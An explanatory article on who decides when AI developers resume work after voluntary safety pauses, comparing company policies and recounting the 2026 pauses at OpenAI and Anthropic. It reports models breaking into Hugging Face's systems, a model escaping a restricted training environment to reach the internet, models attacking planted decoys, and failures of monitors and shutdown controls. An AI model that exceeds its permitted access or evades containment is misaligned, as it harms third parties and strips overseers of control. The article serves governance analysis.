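# Developer self-certification of readiness to resume after a voluntary AI pause

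## What a voluntary pause is and how it can end

In a voluntary pause, an AI developer stops some of its own work without a legal order to do so. The work may be training a model, testing it, using it inside the company or releasing it. In the summer of 2026, two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, each stopped part of their training after their models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems. By early September, both had restarted much of it. Whoever decides to restart has to judge that the danger that prompted the pause has passed or has shrunk enough to accept.

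### Scaling policies

Most promises to pause come from scaling policies, which are published rules that tie dangerous capabilities in a developer's models to the safeguards it must have in place. The idea comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (September 2023) says that such a policy specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying models or making them more capable until those protections improve.

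According to METR, a good policy should cover five things: the limits beyond which scaling becomes unsafe, the protections needed, the tests that give early warning, the response if a model passes the limits, and a way to hold the developer accountable for following the policy. In one of METR's examples, a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. The developer would have to prevent all users, including its own staff, from getting that help. It would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. If it could not prevent the misuse, it would keep the model out of use, even internally. If it could not protect the weights, it would build no more models with such abilities until its security was good enough.

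Under METR's outline, a developer past its limits stops until its protections have "sufficiently improved". METR does not specify who judges what is sufficient, but it does ask that interested parties be able to verify that the developer is keeping its commitments, and that third parties have a chance to criticize.

Anthropic published the first scaling policy that same month. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI. By December 2025, twelve companies had such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA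 only for development, and Cohere had neither.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic did so when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. A developer can still pause without having promised to. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to halt development whenever it thinks fit, even where its policy does not require it. But a pause that no rule triggered may also have no rule for ending it.

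Under a legal moratorium, a government bans some class of AI work for everyone in its jurisdiction, regardless of any one company's test results, and decides when the ban ends. By contrast, a pause under a scaling policy binds one developer, begins with something that developer has found, and ends when its safeguards have caught up. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers stop work together when one of them finds a dangerous capability. It treats this trigger as one of the main differences between its proposal and a general moratorium. METR never meant scaling policies to replace regulation and expected voluntary commitments to fall short.

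California's Senate Bill 53 makes some voluntary commitments legally binding by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But the developer still writes the framework, including any conditions for pausing and resuming.

### What stops and what keeps running

People often speak of a company "pausing AI", as if there were one switch. A developer has at least five kinds of work that it can stop separately:

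- Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of data.
- Reinforcement learning (RL) runs, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding.
- Evaluation, meaning tests of what the model can do and how it behaves.
- Internal use, for example by engineers who hand coding work to a model that the public has not seen.
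- Release to customers.

During an RL run or an evaluation, a model may be running code or using tools connected to a network, so it can do damage long before release. Release brings in outside users, some of them malicious. Alaga and Schuett propose that when a model fails its tests, the developer should halt it, stop work on similar models, restrict access to similar ones already on the market, and hold back related research so that others cannot quickly build the same thing.

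Actual pauses have been narrower. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week stop to RL training on its latest models intended for deployment, and a longer hold on its largest planned RL run. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic stopped some cybersecurity evaluations and its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices tasks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

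A developer that stopped everything, including testing, would cut off most of the evidence it needs to decide when to restart. OpenAI used smaller runs and evaluations to check whether its safeguards worked before it went ahead with the large run. Partial pauses also tend to end in stages. After the July break-in, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one at a time, clearing some under new controls and sending others back for changes. A pause may therefore have no single end date, and a promise of outside scrutiny "before we resume" would have to specify which restart it covers.

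### The five parts of a resumption decision

A resumption decision is a decision that the conditions for restarting work have been met and that work will restart. It has five parts, and arguments about pauses often go wrong by failing to distinguish them.

The **exit condition** is what must be true before paused work may restart. Alaga and Schuett treat the thresholds for stopping and restarting as closely related, but suggest setting the restart threshold higher, so that a paused model has to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. They doubt the decision can be reduced to a formula and expect whoever makes it to need some discretion.

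Real exit conditions leave plenty of room for self-certification. Meta's, as METR quotes it, is that development of a critically dangerous model stops until the company has identified "adequate mitigations". A post on the Alignment Forum, *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, calls OpenAI's condition circular because work halts until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a standard it has not published. An exit condition also doesn't have to concern safety. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one kind of delay lasts until catastrophic risk is contained or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead over its competitors, so a rival's progress could end the delay even if the safeguards had not improved.

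The **evidence** is anything that helps show whether the condition holds, such as test results, monitoring logs, attempts by hired attackers to break the safeguards, and an account of what went wrong. Someone then has to **assess** it. Alaga and Schuett expect the developer to do most of the work during a pause, because only the developer can contain and repair its own model. They add that an auditor who ran the original tests may be best placed to explain why the model failed them, and that a third party should probably oversee the investigation.

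Someone other than the assessor can make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee decides. Alaga and Schuett list several possible decision-makers: each developer for itself, the participating developers by vote (which might break antitrust law), or a third party such as an auditor, industry body or regulator.

The last question is **whom the developer tells**, and when. It may inform its board, its staff, a government or the public. When OpenAI decided in August 2026 to delay its Astra model, it voluntarily informed the US administration, a White House official told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Informing the government of its plans is different from asking permission. The order of events also matters. OpenAI restarted its large RL run on August 28 and gave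 the public that date on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

### Strict conditions, private judgment

Under self-certification, the developer's own people decide whether to resume, and no outside party can block their decision. The term refers only to who decides, so the conditions for ending the pause can be strict or lenient.

Suppose a company called Northfield halts a reinforcement learning run after a model escapes its sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain it. Northfield publishes two strict conditions for resuming. Its monitoring system must catch at least 99% of 1,000 staged escape attempts, and an engineer from a different team must re-inspect every training environment. The inspections go well, but the monitor catches only 984 of the attempts, or 98.4%. Staff conclude that nine of the sixteen missed attempts were faulty and should not count, which raises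 the rate to 984 out of 991, or 99.3%. The head of research signs the form, the run restarts on Monday, and Northfield reports in a blog post on Thursday that it met its conditions.

The people at Northfield may well have been scrupulous, and right that the nine tests were faulty. But despite the strict conditions, Northfield certified itself, because the outcome depended on a judgment call that nobody outside the company saw in time, and nobody outside could have stopped the restart.

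Such judgment calls do go wrong. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated monitors' warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer than they should have been. Strictness and independence are separate, and a pause can have either without the other. For example, a company could give an auditor full power to refuse a restart but ask the auditor to check almost nothing.

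### How far outsiders can be involved

Several arrangements fall between a wholly private decision and one that needs someone else's consent. The table lists them roughly in order of outsiders' influence, from least to most.

| Outside involvement | What the outsider gets | What happens if the outsider objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, perhaps not even news of the pause | No objection can arise |
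| Notice after the fact | News that work has restarted | Criticism comes too late to affect the restart |
| Advisory review | Access to evidence and a chance to advise the developer | The developer may restart anyway, and the public may never learn of the objection |
| Published review before restart | Access to evidence and a public verdict while work is still stopped | The developer may restart anyway, in full view |
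| Approval | Access to evidence and the power to refuse | The work stays stopped |

Self-certification covers every row except the last. A developer that invites a respected reviewer, hands over its evidence and publishes the reviewer's doubts gives up much of its privacy, but it still decides whether to resume. The middle rows still have value, because restarting despite a published objection could hurt a company's standing with its staff, customers or legislators more than ignoring a private memo would.

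Some existing arrangements fit the ladder only loosely. After its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. OpenAI (2026) said the assessment would inform its own technical report. That resembles advisory review, but the assessment covered the incident, not readiness to restart. Anthropic's policy provides for outside experts to comment publicly on its Risk Reports, the periodic documents in which it explains why it judges that its work may continue. Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days of the experts receiving a report, but the policy does not require work to wait for them, so it does not amount to published review before restart. Anthropic has written, however, that it will try to have reviews finished before its board considers a report.

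Requirements for outside approval to resume work have so far been easier to find in proposals than in practice. In one version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, several developers sign agreements with the same auditor and commit to resume paused work only with the auditor's permission. In another version, the law requires the pause and a regulator decides when it ends.

A company's own board is harder to classify because directors can be independent of management, and some have no financial stake in the company. But they are part of the developer, so a restart that needs only their consent is self-certified, even if they can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* mentions regular briefings to the board's Safety and Security Committee about the controls imposed after the break-in. Those briefings kept the information inside the company, however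 independent the committee's members were.

There are three main views on who should decide when to resume. The first gives the final word to the developer's management, which may take advice. The second gives the decision to an independent board or safety team inside the developer, which management could not overrule. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) leans toward this view and urges an end to leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The third requires approval from an outside party, such as an auditor or a public agency. Anthropic's policy has elements of the first and third views. It leaves the final determination to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, but suggests that the industry would probably be best served by having third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments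 are adequate.

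## Who decides under the developers' current policies

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a procedure for ending a pause, so who could restart paused work must be inferred from their general rules on approving development and deployment. Under those rules, the chief executive decides at OpenAI, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide together at Anthropic. Directors can intervene, and Anthropic's must vote in one situation. Outside reviewers can criticize but cannot keep work stopped.

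### The versions in force in December 2026

Anthropic has amended its policy four times since rewriting it in February 2026. On December 2, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, effective July 8, as current.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April of that year. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It does not appear to have published the new version. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, OpenAI wrote that it was still "working on a framework" to codify its new training practices. In early November, the top posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page were about other topics, including a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

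In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy Californian and European law. It covers much of the same ground as the Preparedness Framework but has no rule that halts development. It provides only that a model "may be approved for continued development" if the remaining risk is acceptable, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. California may have trouble enforcing OpenAI's promise to halt, because that promise is in the Preparedness Framework, while OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its legally binding framework under California's Senate Bill 53. Anthropic also handles some of the bill's requirements in separate compliance documents.

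### How Anthropic reaches a decision

Anthropic's decisions run through its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out four steps:

1. Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues criticize the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
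3. The chief executive and the RSO read the report along with the comments. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or deployment.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and who elect members of its board.

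Ordinarily, directors and trustees learn of a decision after two people have made it. The RSO is an employee whose duties include approving development and deployment decisions and interpreting the policy. The policy does not specify who appoints the RSO or who prevails if the RSO and the chief executive disagree.

This process is poorly suited to a restart, since a pause of a few weeks could begin and end between two Risk Reports. The RSO would presumably approve the restart under the general duty to approve development decisions, and the next report would have to discuss the restart only if it involved a noteworthy change in Anthropic's safeguards. Another checkpoint may apply, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on reviewing models before the company uses them internally. In another section, Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the assessment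 of misalignment risk.

Staff have some means of objecting. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Report, and anyone on staff can anonymously report a suspected violation of the policy. Anthropic promises to protect employees who report from retaliation, and to notify the board promptly if a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk. But an employee who thought a restart was premature would have to argue that it violated the policy, which has few rules about restarts.

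Before February 2026, a pause under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) would end once safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Under the present policy, Anthropic instead explains in each Risk Report whether the benefits of its work justify the risks. It could therefore restart work that it considered dangerous in absolute terms, provided it thought the benefits were large enough and admitted the danger.

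### When Anthropic's board and trustees must approve

The chief executive and the RSO decide, with one exception. Suppose Anthropic has stopped work on a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and a rival then releases a model with the same ability and weak safeguards. Anthropic might make the marginal risk argument that restarting would add little danger, since anyone who wants such help can already get it. If such an argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the LTBT must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

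When Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry, it must make extra disclosures. It must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how far that comparison influenced its assessment, and what it gains by continuing. It must also describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

The policy does not specify who determines whether the argument played a major role. Interpreting the policy is part of the RSO's job, so the RSO probably decides whether a vote is needed, and the RSO is one of the two people whose authority the vote would limit. If they justified a restart mainly on the basis of better monitoring and mentioned competitors only in passing, they could proceed without a vote.

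The board must also approve changes to the policy. The chief executive and the RSO propose the changes, and the board consults the LTBT before deciding. Anthropic does not have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so with the board's approval it could loosen a condition during a pause and restart work the same day.

### Outside review at Anthropic

Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge whether Anthropic's conclusions are right. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report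 is significantly redacted, so management cannot avoid a review by insisting that its redactions are minor.

The LTBT can also request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, whether or not those conditions hold. It gained this power in April 2026, along with the power to approve the reviewers. Anthropic proposes the reviewers and consults the board about them. Reviewers must be experts in testing for dangerous capabilities, and neither they nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Anthropic also wants reviewers who have reason to be candid, which rules out groups whose business comes entirely from Anthropic and similar companies.

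Anthropic may withhold from reviewers only the parts of the report that it must for legal reasons, but it can divide the report among several reviewers so that none of them sees all of it. The reviewers then comment publicly on whether they had enough information, whether the reasoning is sound, where they disagree and whether the redactions were reasonable.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it, except when a marginal risk argument requires a vote. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust. With the 30 days allowed for comments, the public might read the reviewers' objections five weeks after the decision. Anthropic may later require reviews to finish before the board and trustees consider a report.

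An unfavorable review has no automatic consequence. Anthropic hopes that reviewers' judgments will "carry significant weight" with the public and its employees, so the pressure would come from embarrassment. A review covers the Risk Report as a whole, so it may not address a restart. Anthropic also hires a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's procedures, but that check does not assess whether its decisions were sound.

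### Delays that depend on competitors

Appendix A of the policy contains Anthropic's only firm commitments to delay work, and all of them depend on what other developers are doing. This condition reflects Anthropic's argument that a pause by one careful developer could let less careful ones set the pace of AI development.

The first applies when Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed to get one. The delay can also end if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

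Another requirement applies when Anthropic is not the only developer with such a model, but has strong evidence that every competitor that has one, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic must then delay its own work until it at least matches those competitors' overall level of safety, which it judges as best it can from outside.

These two commitments leave a large gap, because one careless competitor can be enough to release Anthropic from both. If three companies have highly capable models, two with excellent safeguards and the third with almost none, the first commitment does not apply because Anthropic has no lead, and the second does not apply because not all competitors with such models are safe. The appendix has a third commitment, for cases in which a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar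 cost, but it calls only for "a significant effort" to catch up and does not necessarily involve a delay.

Anthropic writes that it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases to make its models safer. It would have to set the condition for ending such a pause itself.

To end a delay for models that can automate AI research, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone at the company, "up to and including the company's CEO". The CEO is also one of the two people who would decide whether those controls were good enough. Anthropic acknowledges that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

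### Whether the November 2026 statement triggers outside review

In an amended securities filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The same threshold defines "highly capable" models, so the statement may have made outside review mandatory.

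The threshold can be met in two ways. Anthropic's models could become able to replace its entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, with automated research plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. For example, suppose a developer triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, it would make two years' progress in one year, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

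The word "expect" means that a forecast is enough to meet the threshold, but the rule on outside review applies when a report covers a *model* that has crossed it. Anthropic could argue that its forecast concerns models it has not built yet, and that none of the models in its next report qualifies. But under the policy, the threshold reflects the company's definition of highly capable models, and a company whose research is speeding up because of AI is presumably using some model to do it. The more natural reading seems to be that this model qualifies, though the text does not settle the matter.

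Even on that reading, the statement did not start an outside review by itself, because the requirement applies only to a Risk Report that is significantly redacted. The last Risk Report came out in August, so the next is due by February 2027. If Anthropic redacts that report significantly, outside review is probably compulsory. If the company disagreed, the LTBT could settle the question by requesting a review.

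The statement is more relevant to Appendix A, which covers models that Anthropic already has or "will imminently develop". If Anthropic also had clear evidence that no competitor was close, it would have to delay its work until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. Anthropic itself would judge how close its competitors were.

### OpenAI's advisers and management

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee ("OpenAI Leadership") makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. This wording is broad enough to include restarting a paused training run.

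The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members come from several parts of the company, reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on the safeguards. It can then recommend going ahead, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate. Its independence is limited. Leadership appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms that leadership can renew. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", so leadership may decide without waiting for its advice. The group is also supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which seems unlikely to lead to long pauses.

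OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the work of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) mostly in terms of deployments, which include significant uses of a model inside the company. OpenAI can also apply the same process at a chosen point during a model's development if it foresees a severe risk before release. It has not committed to doing so before resuming paused training, so it is unclear whether the SAG would have to review a restart.

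Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI still has the preparedness team behind this process. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but the company says it still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Outsiders have a smaller role at OpenAI than at Anthropic, and outside review is never compulsory. OpenAI will arrange independent tests of a model or its safeguards if it thinks a deployment warrants them and suitable testers are available. The SAG may also ask for an expert opinion, which it considers along with the other evidence.

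OpenAI's rule on marginal risk is also less strict than Anthropic's about who must agree. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it publicly acknowledges the change, and that it remains more protective than the other developer. A rival's release could therefore make a paused model easier to restart. OpenAI leaves this decision with management, whereas Anthropic requires a vote of its board and trustees when marginal-risk reasoning plays a major role.

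### What "Critical" requires

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

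The halt on developing a Critical model lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet the standard for that level. Taken literally, it ends once OpenAI writes the standard down. A separate provision requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. A complete exit condition would combine the two, requiring OpenAI to specify the standard and then meet it. But the framework has no measure of sufficiency for Critical models, and its detailed examples of safeguards are all for the High level. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

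OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update its framework before it had one. On September 1, 2026, it rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, apparently with the April 2025 text still in force. The announcement has a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require. That section could count as specifying the safeguards, because the framework does not set what form a specification must take or who must approve it. By default, management would approve it.

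In the meantime, OpenAI has been setting conditions for training that are not part of its framework. In August it paused the Astra activities that did not yet meet its stricter security controls, and each could resume once it met them (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI has also made new monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The monitoring system samples every token, or fragment of text, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing power needed. These conditions are more concrete than anything the framework requires for Critical models, but management wrote them and could presumably change them.

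OpenAI's September guidelines come closest to a general rule for restarts. In them, the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration. If the revised framework made it binding, every restart of such a run would need a written justification that someone could check.

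### Whether OpenAI's safety committee can stop a restart

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which controls the company. Under the Preparedness Framework, the SSC can review management's decisions and demand reports and information. The board itself may reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". This power is not limited to releases, so the board could order a training run to stop again. But the framework does not require management to ask first, so the board would be overturning a decision management had already made.

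In October 2025, OpenAI made two agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to decide whether to oppose the conversion of its business into a public benefit corporation. The agreements also allow the committee to require safety measures and to halt the release of a model. They do not expressly give it the power to approve resuming training.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, interprets the nonprofit's powers more broadly. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) concludes that the nonprofit has "approval rights over safety and security decisions", such as halting a release. Restarting training after a model has broken into another company's systems is surely a safety and security decision. The power to require safety measures might also let the committee insist on better containment before a run continues.

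The narrower reading fits OpenAI's own account better. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, before the agreements, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as overseeing "major model releases". None of its later policies requires the committee's consent to resume training. The committee can clearly stop a release and could probably interfere with a restart, but it has no written right to be asked before one.

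The agreements do affect how directors would have to think about a restart. Under the agreement that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed, the company's board may consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026) called this the most important of the 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained. The rule covers training as well as release, because it applies to safety and security issues across the whole enterprise. But it is a rule for directors, so it might never apply if management restarted a run without taking the matter to the board.

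Delaware's terms were meant to make the two boards more independent of each other. At the time of the restructuring, they had the same members except for Zico Kolter, the committee's chair. Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be off the company's board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This requirement does not settle whether the directors would use their powers.

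### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The frameworks that four other developers published in 2025 are less specific about restarting work than about stopping it. An early comparison by METR found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties, but none of the four 2025 frameworks gives a board or third party the power to keep work stopped.

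Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 gives the decision to internal councils. When a model reaches an early-warning threshold, the company draws up a response plan, and a body such as its AGI Safety Council approves it. The plan may put deployment or further development on hold until adequate mitigations are available. The council that approved the hold would be the natural body to lift it, but the framework does not specify this. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company. If a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public, the company aims to inform the government, but this gives the government no vote.

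Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, is the clearest of the four about how a pause ends. If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until mitigation practices are sufficient. Executives in charge of its AI governance program, or their delegates, make the final decision on deploying high-risk models. The framework does not separately specify who decides to resume development.

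Under Meta's framework from the same month, a leadership team decides whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve a release. This framework, too, specifies who approves a release but not who would restart training.

xAI's framework of August 2025 is about running systems. If leaving one on would materially raise the chance of a catastrophe, xAI would shut it down temporarily until it had a more targeted response. The framework has no comparable condition for halting training, and so none for restarting it.

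The table compares the six developers, using the policies in force in December 2026 for Anthropic and OpenAI and the 2025 frameworks for the other four.

| Developer | Who would decide to resume | Board's role | Outsiders' role | Published exit conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and RSO | The board and LTBT learn of decisions afterward, but must approve if a marginal risk argument plays a major role | Public review of some Risk Reports, with no power to block | For competitor-related delays, a strong argument that risk is contained, the loss of a significant lead, or matching safer competitors; none for other pauses |
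| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designee, with advice from the SAG | The SSC reviews decisions and can halt releases; the board can reverse decisions | Optional tests and expert opinions | For Critical models, specified safeguards that sufficiently minimize risk |
| Google DeepMind | Probably an internal safety council | Not specified | The company aims to notify governments of serious unmitigated risks | Adequate mitigations are available |
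| Microsoft | Not specified for development; executives decide on deployment | General oversight | No power to block | Mitigation practices have caught up with the risk |
| Meta | Not specified for development; a leadership team approves releases | Not specified | No power to block | Adequate mitigations have been identified |
| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | No power to block | None for training; for a system that has been shut down, a more targeted response |

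## The training pauses of 2026 and how each ended

OpenAI halted some of its training in July 2026 and again in September, and restarted it both times on its own judgment. Anthropic stopped some reinforcement learning (RL) over the summer, later disconnected its internal evaluations from the live internet, and in November postponed pretraining its next model until January. Neither company is known to have needed an outsider's consent to restart. The cases differ mainly in how much the companies told the public and whether they did so while the work was still stopped.

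### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI's first pause followed a July test in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, it was measuring the models' hacking ability on a benchmark and had made them less likely to refuse such tasks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and disclosed it. The following week, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

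OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its commercial products at the time would have prevented the break-in. Its own research apparently lacked protections that its customers' sessions had. Its monitoring had focused on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

OpenAI said in August that it had paused different parts of its work for different lengths of time. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of executing code, then reviewed each workload separately. For two weeks, it also halted RL training on its latest models intended for deployment, including some training of Astra. Meanwhile, it hardened its research environments,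 attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer.

OpenAI also had a second, overlapping worry. On August 7, it determined that Astra, which had no part in the break-in, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, at which its Preparedness Framework requires a halt. Fortune (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had settled on that rating, but the company described the evidence as preliminary in its own post that day. The framework's rule for Critical models can hardly have governed the pause from the start, because *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the pause to July, before the finding on Astra. OpenAI had published no condition for ending a pause that did not start under that rule.

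OpenAI disclosed its pauses in stages. In early August, it told Axios that it was pausing some work. On August 18, it disclosed the two-week halt in the past tense and without dates, so anyone who doubted that two weeks had been enough was too late to object. The large run was still on hold, which left ten days for outside criticism before OpenAI restarted it on August 28. But critics had little information. OpenAI had written that it wanted to assess how models behaved in smaller runs, validate its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding", but it gave no threshold for any of these.

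### What OpenAI disclosed about the August restart

OpenAI's September 1 post covers the restart in one sentence, which says that the run resumed once new safety and security requirements were in place. Some of these requirements were already public from the August post, which described stronger isolation for workloads, more controls between them and the internet, continuous testing against simulated attacks, and wider monitoring. OpenAI published no results showing that this run's environment met the requirements, and it did not name who decided that it did. In July it had promised to take its completed review of the break-in to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee, but neither the August nor the September post mentions either body approving the restart.

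The September post has much more evidence about Astra itself. OpenAI built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in, and planted decoys in the surrounding systems to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, while Sol refused 59%.

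These results are a reasonable argument for releasing Astra. They are weaker evidence for restarting the large run, one of a group meant for future versions. More reinforcement learning can change how a model behaves, so a clean record for one version may not carry over to the next. The decoy tests were also run in simulation, so they could not show whether the real training environment would hold.

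OpenAI first publicly rated Astra as Critical on September 1, four days into the large run, and described in the same post the safeguards it believed such a model needed. The company may well have settled both the rating and the safeguards internally before August 28, but outsiders could not compare the safeguards with the framework's rule until the run was already under way.

No outsider is known to have reviewed the restart. OpenAI had told the US administration that it would delay Astra's release, and METR and Redwood Research were studying the break-in, but neither contact gave anyone outside the company a say over the training run. On September 1, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

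### OpenAI's second pause

On September 20 (23 days after the large run restarted), an internal research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. It then contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A short Reuters item, which KSL carried as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the incident to September 2, five days after the restart. TechSpot's date is probably right, because its article links to OpenAI's own incident report.

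The incident seems to have done little damage, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the Hugging Face break-in was "still the most severe event we've seen". The company's response was more troubling. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes of the worrying activity, faster than the 30 minutes required by OpenAI's August rules, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and staff took about two and a half hours more to halt the run by hand. For the most serious alerts, the rules expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert was in that category, staff halted the run roughly two hours late.

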